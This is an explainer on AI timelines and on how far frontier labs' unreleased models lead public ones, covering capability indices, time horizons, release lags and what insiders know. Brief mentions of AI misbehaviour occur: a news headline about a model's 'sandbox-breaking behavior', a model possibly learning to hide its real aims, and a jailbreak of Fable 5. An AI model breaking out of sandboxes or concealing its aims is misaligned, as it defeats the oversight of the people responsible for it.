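# Expert opinion on AI timelines and the gap between insider and public knowledge of frontier progress

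## What are AI timelines, and who counts as an insider?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability. The level forecasters argue about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A small group of frontier companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Their employees see models, results and plans that the public sees later or never. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, reports that some of these companies' leaders expect AGI within one to four years. Many other experts expect it much later. People outside the companies have to judge how much of that difference comes from private knowledge they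 cannot see.

### Why a date needs a probability and a definition

A timeline is best written as a probability for each date. The numbers below come from a made-up forecaster with one consistent set of beliefs.

| Event | By end of 2028 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some company has, in-house, AI that does most economically valuable work as well as people | 30% | 55% | 80% |
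| AI of that kind is on sale and in wide use | 15% | 45% | 75% |
| AI can do every human job better and more cheaply | 5% | 20% | 50% |

A journalist could truthfully report that this person gives "AGI by 2028" a 30%, 15% or 5% chance. The median, the date at which the probability reaches 50%, falls before the end of 2032 in the top row and in 2040 in the bottom row. Another speaker might say "AGI by 2028" and mean that it is nearly certain.

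Forecasters define AGI differently, and Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions. OpenAI's founding charter defines it in terms of most economically valuable work, while a stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later than the median for "high-level machine intelligence". Forecasters also date different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

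Stating a spread of probabilities also lets other people check a forecast, which they can't do with a vague prediction of "fast progress". In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, predicted the length of the software tasks that the best model at the end of the year would be able to complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by March the forecast already felt much too conservative.

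### From pretraining to release

Developers first train a frontier model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. The team in charge watches the model's prediction error fall and compares it with the error they expected from smaller trial runs. Few other people see these measurements, even within the company.

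The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where software can check the answer, and it has driven much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The training teams see scores on tasks that outsiders may not know exist.

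During internal testing, staff measure the model's abilities and look for dangerous ones. A company may also give a few outside evaluators confidential access. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its main test on a model and publishes the result only once the model is public.

Internal use often overlaps with testing. Employees write code and run experiments with a model that nobody outside the company can buy, so knowledge of it spreads well beyond the people who trained it. This use can be heavy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put its median researcher's use of coding agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices.

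A model is released when customers can use it, though sometimes only a selected group gets access at first. The company usually publishes a system card with the model, describing it and its test results. The release lag is the time from a model's completion or first internal use to its public release. An internal model is one that a company has trained but not released, and some are never released.

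People can know that a model exists without being able to test it. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it the following April. Google DeepMind announced a system for mathematicians in May 2026. The research group Epoch AI lists that system as unreleased and has no overall score for it.

### Insiders, outsiders and the layers between them

An insider is someone with access to a frontier company's unpublished models, data or plans. Everyone else is an outsider, including a well-connected researcher who hears rumors. Insider status applies to one company at a time, so an OpenAI engineer is an outsider to Google DeepMind. It also fades after someone leaves, because within a year customers may be using the models that person knew about.

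Even a current employee may know little about other teams' projects. A team can keep the details of a new training method secret, while the whole company knows how well the latest internal model writes code. Researchers elsewhere hear some of this as rumor, usually without the details needed to judge it. For example, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer on a personal blog, says "some insiders have alluded to" a possible breakthrough in continual learning, in which models keep learning after training. A reader cannot tell from this who measured what, or whether anyone measured anything. The public has access to released models, system cards and whatever data a company decides to publish.

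Some people fit neither category neatly. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic let them interview staff and showed them data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power behind them, test scores of internal models and its own forecasts for future models. The METR staff were insiders during this work, but they could not pass on most of what they learned. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, and notes critics' complaint that METR depends on the company's cooperation.

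### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any comparison between internal and public models needs a common scale. Single benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, serve badly because new models soon score close to 100% on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one equation:

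score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α_b is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one two units above should score about 88%.

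Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, looking for the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that came closest to reproducing all the scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks.

Only differences on the scale are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. GPT-5.5 scores about 158, with an uncertainty range of roughly 155 to 166. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the other measure described below.

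The ECI is a single number, chosen for simplicity, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures what a model can do. Epoch AI found in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude models do better on software benchmarks and worse on mathematics than their general score would suggest. A highly specialized model can get a low score despite being excellent in its field. Developers can also train toward well-known benchmarks, which inflates the score. Epoch AI rates only models with at least four benchmark scores, which few internal models have.

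Anthropic's own version, the AECI, fills some of this gap. It applies the same method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. Anthropic began publishing the AECI in the system card for its Mythos Preview model, but only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, relies on values read off the image. Outsiders can follow the slope of Anthropic's line but cannot rerun the internal tests behind it.

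### The time horizon

METR researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They paid skilled professionals to do a range of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long each took. AI models then attempted the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success on a task to how long the task takes humans. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

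The measure describes how hard a task is for people, not how long a model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

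The measured horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. In early 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half (METR figures, reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*). Estimates at the top of the range are noisy. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from roughly 5 to 66, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. When METR revised the set in January, it disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

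Most jobs are messier than these tests. One of the original authors cautioned in a note for METR (2026) that the tasks involve no collaboration, and that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models operated a computer by sight. Models are also weak at judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations in its November update, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

A company's internal data can look less impressive than the public chart. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique published in November, cites such figures to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate performance on real work. METR times people who are new to a project and therefore slower than the staff who know it, which may explain part of the gap but probably not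 all of it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who defer to insiders tend to make two inferences, either of which can fail: that AI company staff know more about what is coming because their companies have stronger models than the public sees, and that their timelines therefore deserve more trust.

Dates and test scores can settle whether the companies currently have stronger models than those they have released. In the spring of 2026, for example, METR judged that the best internal models probably had 50% time horizons of 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for public models.

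Whether staff know more about what is coming depends on what they have seen. Suppose AI must double its time horizon five more times to reach some milestone, and public data show one doubling every four months. An outsider would expect to wait 20 months. An employee who knows that an internal model is already one doubling ahead would expect 16. An employee whose data show that doublings now take two months would expect 10. Evidence about the pace of progress can therefore matter more than a look at the next model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the METR review, makes an argument of this kind about recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI). It concedes that public models alone could fit a single jump in ability with no lasting change of pace, but argues that adding the internal models rules this out. To show that staff have real foresight,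 someone would have to check whether such private data predicted later results better than public data did.

Trusting an insider's timeline for AGI requires still more evidence, because it relies on quantities that nobody has measured well. METR's January note gives an example from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Changing one assumption, about how sharply the growth of time horizons will speed up, moved the arrival of AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050. Access to inside information only partly reduces this uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organization, with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. METR found that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and the company's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. The best evidence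 that insiders deserve more trust would be a record of dated forecasts in which they beat outsiders on the same questions.

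## How far ahead of public models are the labs' internal models?

Since 2022, frontier companies have usually had a new ability in-house for between about six weeks and ten months before the public could use it. In 2026 the gap has mostly been at the short end of that range. Most of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes periodic risk reports that cover unreleased models. Google, Meta and OpenAI also have unreleased models, and all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Much less is public about when Anthropic's three rivals finished theirs.

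### GPT-4, o1 and Murati's statement

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model in March 2023. The figure comes from the AI safety researcher Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, who would have liked to know at the time how much more intelligent the new model was. OpenAI still had to fine-tune and test GPT-4 during those months, so its staff did not have the finished product for the whole period. Anthropic also had something in-house that year. METR has since identified a model there with the codename "Unreleased 2022", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

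The wait for o1 was longer. In November 2023 rumors spread about a secret OpenAI project called Q*. OpenAI released the resulting model as o1 in September 2024, having trained it by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Buck counts this as ten months of secrecy about a model that was much better than its predecessors in some areas. During that time outsiders knew the project's name but had no test scores. OpenAI probably had only an early form of the method in November 2023, so it may have had o1 itself for much less than ten months.

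In mid-2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told Fortune that the models in the company's labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. The AI critic Gary Marcus read this as confirmation that progress had plateaued. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* took it to mean that no large improvement was likely soon, and added that language models had made no significant progress since GPT-4, especially in logic. Within months, OpenAI released o1, whose main advance was in reasoning.

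Murati's statement may still have been accurate. She was comparing models in OpenAI's labs with models on the market, so her statement didn't cover a promising training method that had not yet produced a finished model. OpenAI had also only recently begun training its next frontier models. The gap between existing models doesn't limit how fast the next ones can improve, so those who took the remark as a forecast were mistaken. Other executives were saying the opposite at the time, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who promised major advances that year.

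### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it on April 7, 2026, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues' *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Buck puts the time from internal deployment to published results at one month. The figures may differ because the model spread through the company in stages. In March, before the announcement, a leaked draft blog post described the model under the name Capybara and warned about its hacking abilities, and Futurism's *The Mythos of Amodei* reported that shares in cybersecurity companies plunged.

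Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores, but most people could not use it. According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), Anthropic had said that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system, and considered it too dangerous for general release. Anthropic gave access to selected partners, including Apple and Nvidia, so that they could strengthen their own software against attack.

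Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a restricted model, and nine days later released Opus 4.7 for anyone to buy. By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the company's earlier AECI trend, and Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above it. After adjusting for nine days of growth in the trend, Mythos Preview led by about 4.5 points. The earlier trend rose 13.6 points a year, so this lead equals about four months of progress at the old pace.

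The public got a comparable model on June 9, at least 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Anthropic released one underlying model that day in two versions, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for approved users. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reported that Fable automatically passed requests on some topics to an older model, Opus 4.8. In its June system card, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. The release closed most of the gap between public and internal models in ordinary coding and office work, but almost none of it in hacking.

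The public lost even this access three days after the release, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 because someone had found a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, expected it back within about two weeks. Later versions kept the same division between Fable and Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, but Opus 4.8, which dates from May, still answers the cybersecurity requests it blocks. Organizations that pass Anthropic's vetting can use Mythos 5.2.

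### Model 2 and its successors

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had a more capable model than Mythos 5, then its strongest released model (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Employees were using the new model, called Model 2, heavily for coding, agents and data generation. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and said it had no plans to release the model.

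Some unreleased models are experiments that offer nothing new. Anthropic's risk report mentions a Model 1, which was about as capable as the Mythos models and which Anthropic did not expect to use widely even internally. Anthropic also told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to sell, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

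Stronger models soon followed. According to The Indian Express's summary of METR's November report, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. On November 9 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are variants of Model 3, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The variants were therefore released roughly 6 to 14 weeks after Model 3 finished training.

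The version of Model 3 that Anthropic released differed slightly from the one its staff had been using. METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. thezvi finds it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model on purpose to stay below a threshold in its safety policy. That is speculation, and later rounds of safety training could have had the same effect. Either way, the public may not get all of an internal model's ability when a version of it is released.

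Model 4 remains unreleased. The system card for Mythos 5.2 gives an AECI score for an "internal model" that thezvi presumes is Model 4. Axios reported in November, citing anonymous staff, that both Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones.

### Three ways to measure the lead

The simplest measure is calendar time. The table separates the wait for information from the wait for use.

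| Model | In-house milestone | Public sees results | Public can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ends, about August 2022 | March 2023, after 7 months | March 2023, after 7 months |
| o1 | Underlying work exists by November 2023 | September 2024, after 10 months | September 2024, after 10 months |
| Mythos Preview | Staff are using it by late February 2026 | April 2026, after at least 6 weeks | June 2026, as Fable 5, after at least 15 weeks |
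| Model 2 | Training ends in July 2026 | August 2026, after 2 to 6 weeks | No planned release |
| Model 3 | Training ends in August or September 2026 | November 2026, after 6 to 14 weeks | November 2026, as Fable 5.2, after 6 to 14 weeks |
| Model 4 | Training ends in September or October 2026 | November 2026, one index score | Not released by early December |

The delay before the public learns about a lab's internal model seems to have shrunk from seven months or more to a few weeks. Part of that drop comes from measuring the delays from different stages. The GPT-4 figure starts at the end of pretraining, while the Mythos Preview figure starts at internal use, which usually comes later. Still, Anthropic publishes scores for models that it does not sell, and OpenAI published nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2022.

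Calendar time also doesn't show how much better the internal model is. A company could have a slightly better model for a year, or a far better one for a month. An index such as the AECI measures the size of the difference, and dividing that by the usual rate of progress converts it into months, but the result depends on the rate chosen. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that, with the change in April 2024. After the change, a 5-point lead equaled only about half as many months.

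The third measure is performance on a company's own research work. It is the most relevant measure of whether AI is speeding up AI development, but also the hardest to check, because the tasks are secret. METR relayed Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.2 solves a clear majority of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. Outsiders can't judge whether solving these tasks would replace a month of anyone's time.

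Model 2 is an example of how far apart these measures can be. The following figures are from Anthropic's August risk report, as set out in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 2 scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI, which thezvi equates with about one month of progress. The gap would be nearly six weeks at the pre-Mythos trend of 13.6 points a year, and about three weeks at the faster pace that METR measured at Anthropic this autumn.

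On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the difference looks larger:

| Model | Score on the researcher-substitution test |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

A rough conversion puts the two results on one scale. thezvi's rule of thumb is that 5 AECI points double a model's chance of success at a given task. A chance above 50% cannot double, so the rule makes more sense for odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the test scores work like success rates, then:

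- odds for Mythos 5 = 0.503 / 0.497 ≈ 1.01
- odds for Model 2 = 0.628 / 0.372 ≈ 1.69
- ratio ≈ 1.67
- equivalent gain = 5 × log₂(1.67) ≈ 3.7 AECI points

By this estimate, Model 2's gain at research was about two and a half times its gain on the general index. If 1.5 points equals a month of progress, 3.7 points equals about two and a half months.

The research score calls for caution, however. Mythos 5 did worse on the test than the older Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic considered Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained. Either the test is noisy or the changes that made Mythos 5 a better product made it a slightly worse researcher. Model 2's gain over Mythos Preview is equivalent to about 2.4 points, which is smaller than its gain over Mythos 5.

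Training and release dates give a third estimate. Model 2 finished training in July, and in November the public got Fable 5.2, the general-use version of Mythos 5.2. thezvi reads the AECI results as showing a gain of almost 5 points for Mythos 5.2 over Mythos 5.1. If Mythos 5.1 was at least as good as Mythos 5, public models had passed Model 2 on the index by November 9 at the latest, so Model 2's lead lasted at most about four months.

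| Measure | Model 2's approximate lead |
|---|---|
| AECI points | 1 month |
| Research test, converted to AECI points | 1.5 to 2.5 months |
| Time until the public had a better model on the index | At most 4 months |

thezvi's explanation for the low index figure is that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not bother to give it a full set of general skills. That fits the index's known weakness with specialized models. But nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it, and the company was itself unsure. Its report says that it had less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task tests no longer register improvements. METR has seen a private version of the same report and concluded that the public one understates how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown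 calls, research group says*.

### Mathematical results that anyone can check

A mathematical proof avoids part of this problem because its correctness doesn't depend on who or what produced it. In 2026, unreleased models began producing proofs that mathematicians cared about.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He proposed that, even in the best arrangement, the number of such pairs grows only barely faster than the number of points. The model showed that in some arrangements it grows faster than that. The Decoder reported that month, in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning", that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

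In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption underlying many results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. It was that any algorithm for 3-SAT must take exponential time in the worst case, with each added variable multiplying the work by at least some fixed factor. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps for n variables, which eventually grows more slowly than any such exponential. According to "The Exponential Time Refutation", a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, OpenAI supplied a proof that software had checked line by line, and other researchers found simpler proofs within days.

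Anthropic had reached the same result separately. Its paper "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input on October 16, ten days before OpenAI released its work. Two rival companies therefore had unreleased systems capable of refuting a central conjecture in the same month, before the public knew of either result. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved using AI.

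These proofs establish a minimum for what internal models can do. Someone who doubts a company's internal benchmark scores can still read a proof and conclude that some system found it. The proofs are weaker evidence of how far internal models are ahead of public ones. A company publishes its successes and may have tried many other problems. It may also have used an enormous amount of computing power on one problem, in which case a public model given the same amount might have done as well.

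It can be unclear which model produced a result. On November 9 the startup Physical Superintelligence published a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computing, and credited an undisclosed Anthropic model running inside its own system. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a news report from North Macedonia, says that Anthropic would neither confirm nor deny that the model was Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released the same day after a preview for selected partners. If the model was Fable 5.2, the proof is little evidence that Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its public ones, because anyone could have paid to use it that same day.

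### The same model with more computing power

Companies can get more out of a model than their customers do, even when both have the same one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a post by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guessed, without giving a calculation, that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. OpenAI's figures suggest that a ratio in the thousands is realistic for some users. Its median researcher's usage of $2,400 a day comes to about $50,000 over a month of working days, or 2,500 times the price of a $20 subscription. This compares list prices rather than computing power, and many subscribers use more or less than they pay for.

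Extra computing power helps most when software can check the answers. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then 1 − 0.999^k, so a customer who tries once will almost certainly fail, while a company that tries 1,000 times will succeed about 63% of the time, and one that tries 10,000 times almost always will. The real benefit is smaller because models tend to repeat their mistakes, so attempts are not independent. Without a reliable check, most of the benefit disappears, because someone would still have to find a good answer among thousands of bad ones.

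Release lag doesn't measure this kind of lead. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2, its customers got nearly the same model its researchers had, but few could afford to run thousands of copies on a single question.

### What most people use

Many people have never tried the best public model. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, described a growing gap in people's understanding of AI, based on which products they use and what they use them for. He contrasted OpenAI's free voice mode, which stumbled over simple questions in videos that people shared on Instagram, with its most expensive coding model, which could work for an hour and coherently restructure an entire code base.

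The programmer Willison (2026) explained why the voice product did so badly. When asked, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, which places it in the era of GPT-4o. Someone who judged AI by talking to it in April 2026 was using technology about two years old. That delay is longer than any release lag in the record, and it had nothing to do with secrecy. Willison observed that a company's talking assistant is not its smartest product, though people naturally assume it is.

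Price adds to the problem. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Claude Opus when it came out. At launch, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions only until June 22, then charge extra until it had enough capacity to return the model to standard plans. By August, thezvi described its adoption as relatively low. Even people who pay for the best model may not notice how much it has improved. Karpathy argued that progress has been fastest where software can check the result, as in programming, and where businesses will pay for it. Someone who uses the same model to polish letters sees much less improvement.

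An engineer at a frontier company and a member of the public can therefore disagree about AI for reasons that have little to do with confidential models. The engineer may use the newest system all day on the kind of work it does best, while the other person judges AI by a free product that is two years behind. That person could close much of this gap with a paid subscription and an afternoon of programming. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Model 4 is smaller, but customers can't close it by buying a subscription.

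### What makes the lag shorter or longer

Competition shortens the gap between internal and public models. Buck argues that OpenAI could keep GPT-4 internal for seven months because its rivals were well behind, and that competition probably rules this out now. Customers can switch, so a company that withholds its best model loses sales to whoever releases first. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits this account. In April it considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public, and two months later it was selling Fable 5 with new safeguards.

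Safety concerns and the risk of misuse lengthen the lag. Axios reported that in August OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built better monitoring. Governments can also cause delays, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. Staff and approved partners often keep their access during these delays.

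Cost also gives a company a reason to keep a very large model internal. Running the model takes scarce chips, which the company can use to serve either paying customers or its own researchers. Anthropic may gain more from an employee's use of Model 2 than from a subscriber's.

The advantage of keeping a model private is the pressure most likely to grow. Model 2 writes code and generates data for Anthropic, so it is useful even without outside customers. Releasing it would give competitors the same help, and they could also train their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. thezvi lists concern about accelerating others as one plausible reason for holding the model back, though Anthropic's only stated reason was that Model 2 was exploratory.

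Which of these pressures is stronger depends on how close the race is. While several companies are within a few months of one another, each has a strong commercial reason to release its models. Buck expects this to change if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it securely ahead. That company could delay releases and use its best models mainly to build the next ones. The lag would then grow, and each month of lag would represent more progress than it does now.

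## What do lab employees know that outsiders do not?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that a job at a frontier company would give a well-connected safety researcher about as much information as seeing 2.5 months into the future. No one has yet produced a better estimate. Employees learn early about their own company's models and training methods, which helps a good deal in predicting next quarter's releases but much less in predicting when AGI will arrive.

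### The crystal ball

Buck imagines choosing between a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know n months from now and the private information he would get from working at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. He asks what n would make him indifferent between the two. If n were zero, the job would teach him nothing new, while a large n would mean that companies keep important things secret for a long time.

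His answer of 2.5 months is a personal guess. The company staff he asked gave a similar median, and he would like someone to run a proper survey. Their agreement is some evidence for his estimate, because they can see both the private information and the public record. But they are a small, informal sample, and they can't describe the private information they considered. He wrote in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before it released Fable 5, so the estimate predates Models 2, 3 and 4.

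The estimate measures how useful the information is "for making AI go well", not how much it improves a forecast. Details of how a company trains its models to be honest could raise n without changing anyone's forecast of when AGI will arrive. The estimate also leaves out the other benefits of the job. One reader replying to Buck pointed out that employees can run their own experiments and learn more from them than from reading about other people's.

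The baseline matters as much as the number, because Buck talks to company researchers all the time and already hears the rumors. Those he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others sometimes volunteer what seem to be important secrets. The crystal ball would show him future rumors as well as future publications.

A member of the public has none of these contacts and would need a larger n. Suppose news typically reaches the public two months after it reaches Shlegeris. The job would then be worth about 4.5 months to an attentive newspaper reader. The two-month figure is invented, since nobody has measured this delay.

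### Safety practice, capabilities and algorithms

Buck divides inside knowledge into three areas and considers safety practice the most important. Employees know which alignment problems keep appearing in current models, how their company trains against them and how it blocks misuse. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Little is public about how frontier companies do it or how they combine it with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. Those details could affect whether a model learns to hide its real aims.

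A reader disputed this example, noting that OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave and that Anthropic has worked on an open implementation of character training. The example and the objection can both be right, because an outsider can read what a company wants its model to be like without knowing how the company made its latest model that way.

Employees also learn how their colleagues react to signs of misalignment, and whom to trust under pressure. None of this is exactly secret, but it is hard to see from outside. Some employees told Buck that inside information had moderately changed their view of the risk from misaligned AI, while others said it had made little difference.

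He ranks knowledge of model capabilities second. This knowledge mattered a lot when OpenAI held back GPT-4 and o1 for months, but by 2026 he thought competition had shortened the delays so much that staff learned about new abilities only slightly before everyone else.

Events since then suggest that this was too low for at least one company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration when it examined Anthropic in the autumn. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but METR estimated a factor of about 2. They are among the best-connected outsiders in the field, and Anthropic's private data surprised them. Secrecy explains only part of the error, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier,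 in the system card for Opus 5.5. Outsiders who believed the company would have been closer to METR's estimate.

Buck considers algorithms the least important area, and thinks companies have few secrets there that matter for safety. He gives three exceptions:

- The Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind published in 2022, are a rule for dividing computing power between a model's size and its training data. The two should grow in step, so a developer with four times the computing power should train a model twice as large on twice as much text. Earlier models had been too large for the amount of text they learned from. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew this before DeepMind published it, and could have predicted that better models were coming at no extra cost.
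- OpenAI was at first secretive about reinforcement learning on written reasoning, the method behind o1.
- OpenAI staff probably learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough for enormous gains.

The last example shows that private information can also lengthen a timeline. An outsider who expected enormous gains from this kind of training would have predicted faster progress than someone who had seen the results.

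Another reader of Buck's essay argued that employees' advantage begins long before a result is finished, because they may work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Many of these ideas fail, so employees know what the company is trying but can't tell what will work. The reader still considered this knowledge far more informative than researchers' social media posts.

### What employees don't know

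Buck estimates that a technical employee knows more than half of what the company's chief executive knows but an outside researcher like him doesn't. Only other teams and senior managers know the rest.

Companies closely follow rumors about their rivals, and Buck often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another, but gossip can mislead. He has heard that OpenAI, while keeping its work on reasoning secret, wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew about it, and so misjudged how far ahead it was.

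Chief executives have the same problem with foreign competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model ten weeks later, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recounts. Amodei knew from Anthropic's own models what American systems could do, but he had to judge Chinese systems on much the same evidence as everyone else.

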